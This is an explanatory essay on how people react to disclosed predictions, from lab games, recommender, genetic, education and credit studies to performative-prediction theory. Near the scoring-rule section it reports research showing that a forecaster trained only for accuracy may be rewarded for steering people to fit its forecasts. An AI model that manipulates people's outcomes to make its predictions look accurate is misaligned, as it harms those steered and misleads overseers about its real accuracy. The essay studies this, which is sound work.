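The difference between AI and people is easier to see when they judge work instead of making predictions. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge the captions. People with the AI judge wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, against 229) but spent less time on them, and their captions were worse for a given length. They also appeared about twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on how often they pasted in text. Bonuses went to the top 30 per cent under each judge, so participants had no reason to care whether the AI was more lenient.

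Rotterdam School of Management (2025) describes research in which people tried to seem more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them, because they thought it would value this. They had reason to adapt because the assessment was still to come. A prediction has already been made when the person acts, so these results do not show that people adapt to AI predictions in the same way.

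### Who believes a forecast

Even if the source matters little, it may matter whether people believe the forecast. Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, using the experiment from Lee's master's thesis. The 238 participants read invented forecasts of their own investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test.

Participants rated the validity of each forecast on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated the astrological forecasts 0.66 points lower than the AI forecasts, but they rated the AI and personality forecasts about equally. They rated unflattering forecasts 1.19 points lower than flattering ones, so whether a forecast was flattering made more difference than whether it came from an AI or from astrology.

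People who believed the forecasts from astrology and the personality test also tended to believe the AI's. Each extra point of belief in the astrological forecast went with an extra 0.31 points of belief in the AI forecast, and each extra point for the personality forecast went with an extra 0.46. Some people may be more inclined to believe forecasts about themselves. But each participant received either three flattering forecasts or three unflattering ones, and Lee and colleagues do not list this difference among their controls for the comparison. People who received flattering forecasts would rate all three highly even if they were no more credulous than others.

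Lee and colleagues also looked at individual traits. Participants who scored 20 points higher on the paranormal belief scale, about one standard deviation, rated the AI forecasts' validity about 0.4 points higher. People with a positive attitude to AI and people interested in their own investing also rated the forecasts more valid, while conscientious and older people rated them less valid. Willingness to think analytically, familiarity with AI and self-reported gullibility made no clear difference.

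All of these results concern belief rather than behavior, because participants did not invest again after reading the forecasts. If they had, a participant who rated a flattering forecast as highly valid might have invested as before, and one who dismissed an unflattering forecast might still have become more cautious.

In Naito and Shirado's experiments, one-boxing had no detectable connection with people's attitudes to AI or their beliefs about free will, which suggests that people can behave in ways their beliefs don't predict. One-boxing was more common among people who rated their AI literacy higher, meaning their ability to recognise, use and evaluate AI systems (p = 0.011). Naito and Shirado take this as evidence that the effect does not come from a poor understanding of AI.

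That finding is tentative. Participants rated their own literacy, so the scores may reflect confidence more than knowledge. They also gave these ratings after they had made their choice and seen what was in the box. The analysis was exploratory and covered many traits, so one or two could have reached significance by chance. The only other trait associated with one-boxing was a taste for risk (p = 0.003). Giving up a sure dollar for a box that may be empty is a gamble, and people who like gambling may take it whatever they think of the AI.

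### Expectations about a balloon and a card game

Two further experiments changed what people expected and then measured their behaviour, but neither included a prediction of what the participant would choose. One involved no AI, so it helps show how much expectations can affect behaviour without one.

In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (2017), Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen had 40 students inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump added money but made it more likely that the balloon would burst and the money would be lost. Students could stop at any time and keep what the balloon had earned. They played 60 balloons with no forecast, 60 after reading that the chance of explosions might fall, and 60 after reading that it might rise. Half the students received the two forecasts in the opposite order, and the actual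 odds stayed the same across all three rounds.

| Forecast | Average pumps (balloons that did not burst) | Balloons burst (out of 60) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.85 | 25.2 | €32.30 |
| Explosions may become more likely | 5.29 | 22.0 | €29.84 |
| Explosions may become less likely | 6.24 | 27.9 | €32.09 |

Players took fewer risks after the bad forecast and more after the good one, and the difference lasted for all 60 balloons. Petropoulos Petalas and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy because players earned less after the bad forecast than after the good one. But players earned no more after the good forecast than with no forecast, so only the bad forecast changed earnings in the direction it predicted.

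Players stopped sooner after reading that balloons might burst more easily, so they burst fewer of them. They burst more after the reassuring message. If the forecast had been about how many balloons would burst, the players' reaction would have made it less likely to come true, just as a flood warning can reduce the number of people who drown.

The players seem to have believed the messages. They rated the messages' influence on their expectations at 5.1 out of 7, and they reported noticing changes in when the balloons burst, especially after the good forecast, although nothing had changed. The balloons burst unpredictably, which made a false forecast hard to detect. The round without a forecast always came first, so practice may explain some of the differences between it and the later rounds.

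In the other experiment, the expectation was about the players' own abilities. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, recruited 30 people and analysed the results of 27. Participants wore a cap that recorded their brain activity. The researchers told them that an AI would use the recordings to play inaudible sounds that improved their thinking, but the system played no sounds. In the game, participants briefly saw a set of cards, which the computer then shuffled too fast for anyone to follow. They then turned over cards to win points, at the risk of turning over one that would lose them many more. Each participant played once with the system supposedly on and once with it off.

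Participants expected to score about 480 points with the system on and 347 with it off. Being told it was on had no clear effect by itself on how many cards they turned over. But the more extra points a participant expected from the system, the more cards they turned over when they thought it was on.

Villa and colleagues conclude that people take more risks only if they expect an improvement. The result is tentative, because the study had only 27 participants and the researchers did not assign expectations at random. People who expected a large improvement may have differed in other ways from those who did not. But a general taste for risk alone does not explain the result, because it should have affected both of the games each participant played.

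The experiment also shows how hard it is to measure belief. After learning about the deception, 14 of the 27 participants said they had fully believed in the system and 11 said they had been slightly suspicious. Yet on average, the suspicious participants had expected about as many extra points as the believers. Some may have doubted the system only in hindsight, and others may have had doubts at the time but still expected it to help.

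### Whether people have to believe the predictor

A hidden prediction can affect people only if they think it exists. It does not take much to convince them, since the words "AI system" were enough in the box task.

Believing that the predictor is accurate is not enough to make people react to its predictions. In the box experiments, people who kept the sure dollar rated the AI about as highly as people who gave it up. In the investment game, borrowers thought the experts and the algorithm were equally accurate, but an ignored warning lowered average repayments only when it came from the algorithm.

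Strong confidence in the predictor does not seem to be necessary either. On average, one-boxers trusted the AI too little for evidential reasoning to favour taking one box, and Bauer and Gill's borrowers did not adjust their beliefs more when they trusted the prediction more. But both findings rely on self-reported trust, and Villa and colleagues' suspicious participants suggest that such reports are unreliable. A more convincing test would vary the predictor's accuracy and tell participants what it was. In the box task, for example, some people could face a predictor that is right 55 per cent of the time and others one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Only the more accurate predictor would give an evidential reasoner a reason to take one box, so similar rates of one-boxing in both groups would mean that confidence in the predictor matters little.

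Greater confidence could also make a prediction less likely to come true. This seems to have happened in a 1975 study by Hannah, Hannah and Wattie, where participants more often defied the predictions that the researchers had described as fairly or highly accurate.

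## Whether the effect appears outside economic games

Streaming services predict how many stars a viewer will give a film, lenders use scores that predict whether a borrower will pay on time, and some universities show students the grade they are likely to get. The evidence on how people react to such predictions comes from marketing, medicine and education, mostly from studies designed to answer other questions. These studies often measured something other than the predicted behaviour. For example, a student who practises more after seeing a low predicted grade has reacted to it, but researchers need the exam result to know whether the prediction came true.

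### Predicted ratings and targeted advertisements

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like something they have not tried yet. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether seeing such a prediction changes people's opinions. In the first two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the prediction they had seen.

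Here the researchers did measure what the system had predicted, because it predicted a rating and people then gave one. It is less clear what changed, because a viewer who sees a prediction of four stars may enjoy the programme more, or may rate it higher without enjoying it more. In King and Mertens's terms, the first would be a substantive change and the second an interpretive one.

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three further experiments, in which people said what they would pay for digital songs. In the first, the researchers assigned the ratings at random, so a high rating was no evidence that the listener would like the song. The ratings still affected what people would pay, even after the researchers controlled for listeners' tastes. In a magazine article that Low (2018) reposted, Adomavicius and colleagues wrote that people would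 pay 12 to 17 per cent more for each extra star. But the ratings predicted how much people would like a song, not what they would pay, so this experiment did not test whether the predictions came true.

The same team, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, has since taken the effect as established and studied its details. *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* compares personal predictions with average ratings from other users, and *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) is about whether a different display would weaken the bias. Both papers usefully extend the earlier work but don't independently replicate it.

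People who know that an advertiser chose them because of the websites they visit can work out what the advertiser thinks they are like, even though the advertisement makes no explicit prediction. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue in *An Audience of One* that the advertisement then acts as a label.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant with "sophisticated" American food. The researchers told some students that the advertisement was targeted based on their browsing, told others that it was based on characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. The browsing group was the most likely to think the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes, and the most likely to say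 they would buy a discount coupon. Students who thought the targeting was based on characteristics such as age and gender were no more interested in the coupon than those given no reason.

The students only stated an intention. In another experiment, people who saw a targeted advertisement for an environmentally friendly product were later more likely to donate to an environmental cause. That is closer to real behaviour, though the advertisement implied that they were interested in a product, not in donating.

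Summers and colleagues think the advertisements changed how people saw themselves. Bauer and Gill proposed the same explanation for their investment game in 2021 but later came to doubt it. The explanation has a limit, because in the advertising experiments, advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. In the investment game, however, the predictions that changed people's behavior were the wrong ones. Both results make sense if people accept a label when they can't easily check it, since most people know whether they like hiking but few know how much they ought to return in an investment game.

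### Genetic results and bodily reactions

Beliefs about genetic risk can affect how the heart responds to exercise, which people cannot choose as they would a programme's star rating. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, Turnwald and colleagues (2019) tested people's genes and then gave them results at random, so what people believed about their risk was unrelated to their real risk. People who believed they carried a genetic risk of obesity showed matching bodily responses, for instance in how their heart and lungs worked during exercise. The effect of the belief was sometimes larger than that of the gene. The study measured these short-term signs of risk, not obesity itself.

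A newer experiment had a different result. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses to acute stress*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) took cheek swabs from 76 healthy people and gave them made-up genetic results. The researchers told one group that its members were probably very susceptible to stress, and would therefore release more stress hormones and have a larger rise in heart rate. They told a second group that it had low susceptibility, and a third that it had low susceptibility but a high risk of diabetes. All the participants then did a mock job interview on camera. They gave a speech to two assessors who showed no reaction, and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17.

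People in the first group were more worried and felt more restless, both after reading the result and after the interview. The diabetes group did not react the same way, so bad news alone did not cause this. But the prediction was about hormones and heart rate, and the result had no significant effect on either. On this evidence, the prediction did not come true, though with only about 25 people in each group, Vogel and colleagues could have missed a small effect.

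People who receive real results can try to act on them. *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* (2016) reports a trial with 569 healthy adults in Cambridgeshire. All received standard lifestyle advice, and two thirds also received an estimate of their risk of type 2 diabetes, based on either their genes or other measurements. Eight weeks later, neither group that received an estimate had changed its physical activity significantly more than the group that received only advice, so there was no sign that the estimates had made people give up or try harder. For the genetic estimate, the margin of error excluded an effect as large as the trial was designed to detect.

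Smaller trials have found reactions in both directions. *Impact of recognition of genetic information related to BMI* (2025) describes 100 young adults, 65 of whom learned about their genes for body weight. The 36 with high-risk results ate more fat and fast food than the group that learned nothing, as a self-fulfilling prediction would require, but they also exercised more. The comparison is imperfect because the group that learned nothing included people with and without high-risk genes. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders on motivation* (2016), a review of earlier trials, found similarly mixed results in clinical studies lasting one to 12 months. Three reported a difference in what people said they ate, and two did not. None of these trials could show whether the predictions of illness came true.

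Fitness trackers and smart rings score their users every day, but the trials closest to this subject tested feedback about the past, which cannot make itself come true because the events are already over. In *Oura Ring Behavioral Feedback Intervention for Alcohol Reduction in Young Adults* (2025), 30 people saw a ring's scores for their sleep, activity and "readiness", and 30 did not. *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of AI-Generated Personalized Sleep Feedback* (2026) reports a pilot in which school footballers received AI feedback each morning on the previous night's sleep. Their sleep efficiency improved relative to a comparison group's.

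### Students and borrowers

*The effect of providing learning analytics on student behaviour and performance* (Hellings and Haelermans, 2022) reports the trial that comes closest to testing a disclosed prediction over a longer period. It involved 556 first-year students on an eight-week programming course at a Dutch university. A random half had access to a dashboard that showed their predicted grade and whether they were likely to pass, along with their progress and the average for the year group. A weekly email reminded them to look at it.

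These students did slightly better in the online exercises, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but no better in the final exam. Software engineering students with the dashboard got higher exam grades than those without it, while game development students with the dashboard got lower ones. Nobody predicted that difference, and it may be due to chance, since the researchers looked at several subgroups.

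An average effect of zero could also hide self-fulfilling predictions. If low predicted grades discouraged some students and high ones encouraged others, the two effects could cancel out. Researchers could test this by comparing students who saw a low prediction with students who had an equally low prediction but never saw it. The data should allow this, because the model made predictions for the whole year group. However, the dashboard's other contents and the weekly reminder might still explain any difference.

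Other universities have used predictions as warnings. In *Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance*, Klenke, Massing and colleagues (2021) emailed statistics students whom a model had given a low chance of passing. The estimated effect was positive but too imprecise to be confident in. Hasan and Khan ran a randomised trial with 65 students, in which those sent messages based on machine-learning forecasts passed at a significantly higher rate. If such warnings work, they make the prediction of failure less likely to come true. This differs from the reactance that Gorny and colleagues were looking for, because a student can study harder to avoid failing without objecting to being predicted.

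A large field experiment in Chile shows this most clearly. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, gave university applicants personal estimates of their chances of admission. Among those who had previously had no place, the probability of getting one rose by 44 per cent. They also found that a larger version of the programme raised admission rates. Applicants also received information about the courses, so the estimates may not be the only cause of these increases. But an estimate that a person will probably be rejected from everything on their list is useful because they can change the list.

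The best evidence on borrowers comes from the United States, where lenders use the FICO score to predict repayment. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Some received messages saying they could look up their score. They made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their scores, so some had probably learned that their credit was worse than they thought.

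The score is meant to predict late payment. Paying on time therefore makes the prediction less accurate for somebody with a low score and more accurate for somebody with a high score. The average improvement does not separate these two cases, but it would be unexpected if bad scores generally made people behave worse.

What people expected beforehand may explain some of these differences. Macías, Santero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Relative Performance Feedback Improve Academic Outcomes?*, told half of 386 Spanish students how their midterm result ranked in their class. Students can react to a ranking much as they would to a prediction, although it describes past performance. Those who had expected a much better grade than they got improved their final exam score by 0.67 points out of 10. Those who had expected a worse grade than they got scored 0.43 points lower, though this estimate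 is much less certain. The good news may have made them relax. If so, a favourable prediction could make itself less likely to come true, as a warning can.

### Asking a chatbot about oneself

People can now ask a chatbot for a forecast about almost any part of their lives. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (*LLMs as Oracles*, 2026) studied how often people ask chatbots for personal judgements. They count a question as "oracle" use when the person asks the chatbot to make the judgement instead of helping them make it.

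Their typology has four such roles, in which the chatbot interprets somebody's behaviour (including the user's own), evaluates something, makes a decision or writes a message for the user. Each role has an alternative that leaves the judgement to the user. For example, somebody can ask what to consider when choosing a job instead of asking which job to take. The evaluator role includes both predictions about the future and questions such as whether a manager was unfair, so the figures do not show how many people asked for a forecast.

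Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. It classed 18 per cent of the prompts in one collection and 38 per cent in the other as subjective personal questions that fitted one of the roles. When people asked for an interpretation or an evaluation, they left the judgement to the AI more than nine times out of ten. In the older collection, which runs from February 2023 to May 2024, both kinds of request grew as a share of the personal questions, but only requests for interpretation grew significantly as a share of all prompts.

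The researchers also analysed 140,834 donated messages that 52 people had sent to chatbots between December 2022 and August 2026. Oracle use rose steadily over that period, mainly because people asked for more interpretations and decisions. Cheng and colleagues had selected regular users who already discussed personal matters with a chatbot, so the sample was not typical. The chatbots also changed a great deal in those years, so the trend does not necessarily mean that the users became more dependent. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most common type of request.

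Two further studies examined possible causes. In the first, 520 people discussed a decision they were facing with either an AI or what they believed was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0 per cent of messages to the AI and 11.1 per cent of messages to the supposed human. The supposed human was a language model playing a part, so its style may explain some of the gap. People who described AI in warmer terms also made more oracle requests.

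The chatbot's behaviour also affected how often people made oracle requests. In three weeks of conversations with 1,015 people, these requests made up 4.4 per cent of messages to a balanced chatbot, 5.4 per cent to one that flattered its users and 5.5 per cent to one that challenged them. The difference is small, but people asked the flattering chatbot for more of these judgements as the weeks passed.

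These findings show how often people seek such answers. Cheng and colleagues analysed what people asked but did not test whether the replies changed what people believed or did, so the findings are not evidence that the answers come true.

### How ordinary life differs from the games

In the investment game, borrowers who fulfilled a bad prediction by repaying less kept more money. In ordinary life, a student who fulfils a prediction of a low grade fails the course, and a borrower who misses payments, as a poor credit score predicted, finds it harder to get the next loan. So in most of the field trials, unlike in the game, people benefit from proving a bad prediction wrong. This could explain why bad scores reduced repayments in the game while information about scores reduced late payments in the field. The stakes outside the game are also much higher than 30 cents, so an excuse to behave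 badly matters less.

Time may matter as well. The clearest movements towards a prediction came soon after people saw it.

| What people saw | What researchers measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating of a programme | The viewer's own rating | Straight after viewing | Moved towards the prediction |
| Advertisement implying sophisticated taste | Stated interest in a coupon | Same session | Moved towards the label |
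| Invented susceptibility to stress | Hormones and heart rate | Same session | No significant change |
| Predicted grade and chance of passing | Exam grade | Within about eight weeks | No overall change |
| Estimated diabetes risk | Physical activity | After eight weeks | No significant change |
| Notice that a credit score was available | Late payments | Over months | Fewer late payments |

An anchor may wear off before an exam eight weeks later. A delay also gives people time to study, ask for help or change their plans. But the studies with short delays were mostly about tastes, and those with long delays about health, grades and debts, so the table cannot show whether the delay itself caused the difference in results.

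Outside the games, a prediction also tends to change in response to what the person does. A credit score rises when somebody pays on time, and the dashboard's predicted grade depended partly on the exercises students had completed. People can therefore try to improve the number, whereas Bauer and Gill's borrowers could not change theirs. Seeing the prediction repeatedly may strengthen this effect, or people may stop looking at it.

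People also cannot always choose whether to fulfil a prediction. Anybody in the investment game could return 9 units or 14, but a student cannot simply decide to pass. Other people may help bring about the predicted outcome. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, a set of eight studies on job interviews, evaluators who saw an AI's scores anchored on them and gave less weight to their own judgement.

A chatbot's forecast is often advice too. If it tells somebody they will regret staying in their job, they may resign, and then nobody can find out whether they would have regretted it. If it tells them they will probably resign within a year, they may take this as encouragement. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users can also predict a resignation correctly without having influenced it, because somebody who has nearly decided to resign will probably make that obvious.

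### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a chatbot predicts what its users will do in real life and researchers compare users who see the prediction with users who don't. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Users could discuss something they might do in the next month, such as applying for a particular job, and agree to let researchers check whether they did it. The chatbot would make a prediction about every user but show it only to a randomly chosen half.

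The researchers would then look separately at people the chatbot predicted would apply and people it predicted would not. Suppose that, in the second group, 60 in 100 don't apply when the prediction is hidden and 75 in 100 don't apply when they see it. Showing the prediction would have made it come true for about 15 more people in every 100. If only 45 in 100 didn't apply after seeing it, showing the prediction would have made it come true for about 15 fewer. Another set of participants could receive advice but no prediction, to test whether the prediction adds anything to the advice.

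*Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages* (2025) describes a planned trial that may provide part of the answer. The trial is designed to vary the daily messages sent to people recovering from alcohol use disorder, including whether they see a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability that they will start drinking again. Enrolment was due to start in December 2025 and continue for about three years. Comparing people who saw a high probability with people whose equally high probability was hidden could show whether the warning prevents a lapse or makes one more likely. But these participants have a strong reason to prove a bad forecast wrong, so the result may not apply to someone who is only wondering whether to change jobs.

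## When an announced prediction can be right, and what its accuracy then shows

A forecaster who knows that people will react to a forecast could try to allow for the reaction in advance. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this was hopeless for economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was about. But in 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that under one fairly mild condition, at least one forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it.

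### A forecast that stays correct once announced

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. Suppose a lender announces that a share *f* of its borrowers will repay, and a share *R*(*f*) then do. The forecast is correct if *R*(*f*) = *f*. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line showing how borrowers react starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, because *R*(*f*) can't be less than 0 or more than 1. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point, called a fixed point, is correct.

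The condition is that the reaction is continuous, so that a slightly different forecast produces only a slightly different outcome. The reaction can still be strong, or push the outcome away from the forecast. Suppose 90 per cent of borrowers repay when the lender announces that nobody will, 30 per cent repay when it announces that everybody will, and the share falls at a constant rate in between. If the lender announces that 56.25 per cent will repay, then 56.25 per cent do. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) restates the result that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists.

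The proof doesn't show which forecast that is. To work it out in advance, the lender would have to know how borrowers react to forecasts it has never announced. There may also be no correct forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

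Continuity is a bigger problem when the forecast is about one person. If a lender can say only "you will repay" or "you won't", and the borrower is determined to do the opposite, either forecast will be wrong. A forecast of the borrower's probability of repaying could still be right, but only if the actual probability changes gradually with the announced one.

### What happens when the lender retrains on its own results

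Suppose that 60 per cent of borrowers would repay if they heard no forecast, and that an announcement moves the result three tenths of the way towards itself:

*R*(*f*) = 0.6 + 0.3(*f* − 0.6).

To find the correct forecast, set *R*(*f*) equal to *f*. This gives 0.7*f* = 0.42, so *f* = 0.6.

A lender that doesn't know this might begin by announcing 80 per cent, and 66 per cent would repay. If it retrains its system on that result and announces 66 per cent, 61.8 per cent repay. If it then announces 61.8 per cent, 60.5 per cent repay. With each new forecast, the error falls to three tenths of its previous size, from 14 points to 4.2 and then to about 1.3.

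The 0.3 in the formula is its slope, which measures how strongly borrowers react. Other slopes give very different results, even if the lender always starts at 80 per cent and announces each result as its next forecast.

| Slope | First four forecasts (%) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80, 66, 61.8, 60.5 | Settles at 60 |
| 1 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | Every forecast is correct |
| 1.5 | 80, 90, 100, 100 | Settles at 100, the highest possible share |
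| −0.5 | 80, 50, 65, 57.5 | Swings from side to side and settles at 60 |
| −1 | 80, 40, 80, 40 | Never settles |

With a slope of 1, a forecast that 80 per cent of borrowers will repay causes 80 per cent to repay, and a forecast of 20 per cent causes 20 per cent to repay. The lender's record is perfect in both cases, so no one could tell from it that 60 per cent would have repaid without a forecast.

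With a slope of −1, borrowers defy the forecast so strongly that the lender is wrong by 40 percentage points every time. A forecast of 60 per cent would be correct, because 60 per cent of borrowers would repay if the lender announced it, but the lender never reaches that forecast by simple retraining. It could do so by averaging its last two results.

With a slope of 1.5, forecasts of 0, 60 and 100 per cent are all correct. Retraining moves the forecast away from 60 per cent unless the lender starts exactly there. A first forecast of 61 per cent eventually leads to everybody repaying, and one of 59 per cent to nobody repaying.

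A forecast can be correct without being self-fulfilling. When the lender with a slope of 0.3 settles at 60 per cent, its forecast has changed nothing, because 60 per cent would have repaid anyway. But suppose borrowers regard 50 per cent as normal and react to how far the forecast is from that, so that *R*(*f*) = 0.6 + 0.3(*f* − 0.5). The correct forecast is then about 64.3 per cent, and roughly four borrowers in every 100 repay only because the lender announced it. A discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that "self-fulfilling" should perhaps require at least two fixed points. That would exclude this example, even though the forecast is correct only because it was announced.

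### Stable models and accurate ones

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues brought the same idea into machine learning and called it performative prediction. The economists had studied a single public forecast, such as a predicted price. Perdomo and colleagues studied models that make a separate prediction for each person, whose behaviour or recorded traits may change in response.

A model is called stable if, once it is in use, no other model of the same kind would fit the resulting data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data never give a lender using the model a reason to doubt it.

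Perdomo and colleagues also proved a condition under which retraining leads to a stable model. Let *ε* measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. Let *γ* measure how sharply the penalty for errors curves around the best model, and *β* how strongly the slope of that penalty responds to changes in the data. Retraining converges if *ε* is smaller than *γ*/*β*, and each round reduces the distance from the stable model to at most *εβ*/*γ* times its previous value. If the lender in the first example penalises squared errors, *γ* and *β* are equal and *ε* is 0.3, which is why each error was three tenths of the last.

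The basic theory assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way. But real borrowers who saw last year's forecast turn out wrong might ignore this year's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite later work in which people trust inaccurate predictions less and so are less influenced by them.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Suppose the formula with a slope of 0.3 now gives one borrower's probability of repaying. The lender scores its forecast by the squared difference from the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. A forecast of 60 per cent is exactly right and has an average penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 67.5 per cent is too high, because it raises the real probability only to 62.25 per cent. Yet its average penalty is slightly lower, at about 0.238, because an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50 per cent.

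Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe, provided their forecasts don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when forecasts do affect the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. A developer who trains an AI system only for accuracy may therefore be rewarding it for making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

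*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a way to avoid that reward by making training ignore the forecast's influence on the outcome. The system then ends up at a fixed point, but which one depends on where training starts and how the search works. In the example with a slope of 1.5, these details could determine whether everybody repays or nobody does.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters who can randomise can be right on average even if the outcome does not respond continuously to the forecast. In the paper's example, adapted here to a borrower, any forecast up to 50 per cent makes the real probability of repayment one point higher than announced, and any forecast above 50 per cent makes it one point lower, so no single forecast is right. But a lender who tosses a coin to choose between 50 per cent and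 a number just above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel out.

Perdomo proves that an algorithm can learn to do this for any reaction, as long as the outcomes lie within fixed limits. The algorithm makes forecasts, observes what happens, and adjusts. Its forecasts end up calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of borrowers given a 70 per cent chance of repaying do repay. They can also be calibrated within chosen groups of borrowers.

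Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In the coin-toss example, everybody receives a forecast of about 50 per cent, which does not help identify who will repay. If a lender announced a 0 per cent chance of repayment, 1 per cent of borrowers would repay. If the lender announced 100 per cent, 99 per cent would repay. Both forecasts are almost perfectly accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to choose the one that leads nearly everybody to repay.

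This supports a recent objection to the whole field. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that researchers treat the influence of predictions as a technical problem with an equilibrium to find, when it calls for continuous involvement by institutions. Somebody does have to decide which equilibrium is worth having, since that can't be settled mathematically.

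### Accuracy that comes from telling people

The theory suggests that a model's record can improve without the model getting any better. Bauer and Gill found signs of this in their investment game. The same algorithm was 19.4 per cent more accurate when borrowers knew that they and the investor had both seen its prediction than when borrowers did not hear of any prediction.

A second measure improved less. Bauer and Gill also calculated how often the algorithm scored a borrower who had returned more than 10 units above one who hadn't. Guessing would be right half the time. The algorithm was right 56.7 per cent of the time in the group without predictions and 60.3 per cent in the group with them. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between groups of about 100 people.

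Even a worthless score can become more accurate when people react to it. Suppose a lender uses a score that marks everybody born in the first half of the year as likely to pay late and everybody else as likely to pay on time. It has 100 borrowers from each half of the year, and if they never see their scores, 40 in each group pay late. The score is then right for 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second, or half of all borrowers. Now suppose that seeing the scores raises late payments to 50 in the first group and lowers them to 30 in the second. The score is then right for 50 people in the first group and 70 in the second, or 60 per cent of all borrowers.

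If the lender retrains its system on these results, the new data will show a real correlation between birthdays and late payment. Bauer and Gill warn that disclosure could hide discrimination in the same way. If a biased model wrongly gives low scores to members of some group, and they react by doing worse, the evidence that the model was wrong disappears. A manager who hires people despite low scores and then sees them struggle may also wrongly conclude that overruling the software was a mistake. As in Naito and Shirado's five-round task, the record alone can't show why accuracy rose.

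### Tests that separate a good model from a persuasive one

The lender could find out by still scoring everybody but hiding the scores from a randomly chosen group. In that group, the birthday score would be right half the time, which is its real accuracy. Comparing that group with everybody else would also show how people react to their scores.

The lender would need nearly 400 people with a bad score who saw it, and as many who didn't, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in late payments from 40 to 50 per cent at the usual level of significance. It would also have to stop borrowers from discussing the scores with each other. Those who didn't see their score would be at a disadvantage, since they couldn't correct a mistake in it or use it as a warning.

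Alternatively, the lender could run the system for a year before showing anyone a score. This would treat everyone alike, but it would delay any benefit, and the economy might change before disclosure begins. The year would therefore give a good measure of the model's accuracy but a weaker one of the effect of disclosure. Assigning scores at random, as researchers did with the genetic results, would measure people's reactions most directly, but a real lender could hardly justify giving customers false scores.

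None of these tests works for people who never get the chance to prove a prediction wrong. King and Mertens describe doctors who predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies, and nobody learns how the patient would have fared on life support. They accept that controlled studies can expose self-fulfilling predictions, but point out that people often have to act on predictions before anyone can run such a study.

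### Whether a prediction that comes true can still be faulty

People usually criticise self-fulfilling predictions for the harm they do, such as making a struggling borrower's debts worse. King and Mertens argue that something is wrong with them even apart from the harm. They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, and don't know that a software bug has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime, so the predictions seem to work. Another changes which officers patrol those areas but not how many, and soon notices that the predictions are no good.

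The software is equally bad in both cases, but only the second captain has a reason to complain about it. King and Mertens call the first captain's mistakes "errors without error signals". They also think such predictions make it hard to hold anyone responsible, because the people who make them can say they were only describing what would happen, and the people who use them can say they were only planning for it.

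When an employee reacts to their own low score by making less effort, the firm has the further excuse that the employee chose to do so, which is partly fair. But the firm gave the employee a reason to expect little of themselves, so it would be wrong to count the result as proof that its software works.

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) expect more of the people who build and use risk scores. They imagine an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is arrested for a drug offence. A risk tool rates him as likely to reoffend, so the judge sends him to prison for five years. He joins a gang there for protection and kills a man after his release, so the prediction comes true, but only because the judge acted on it.

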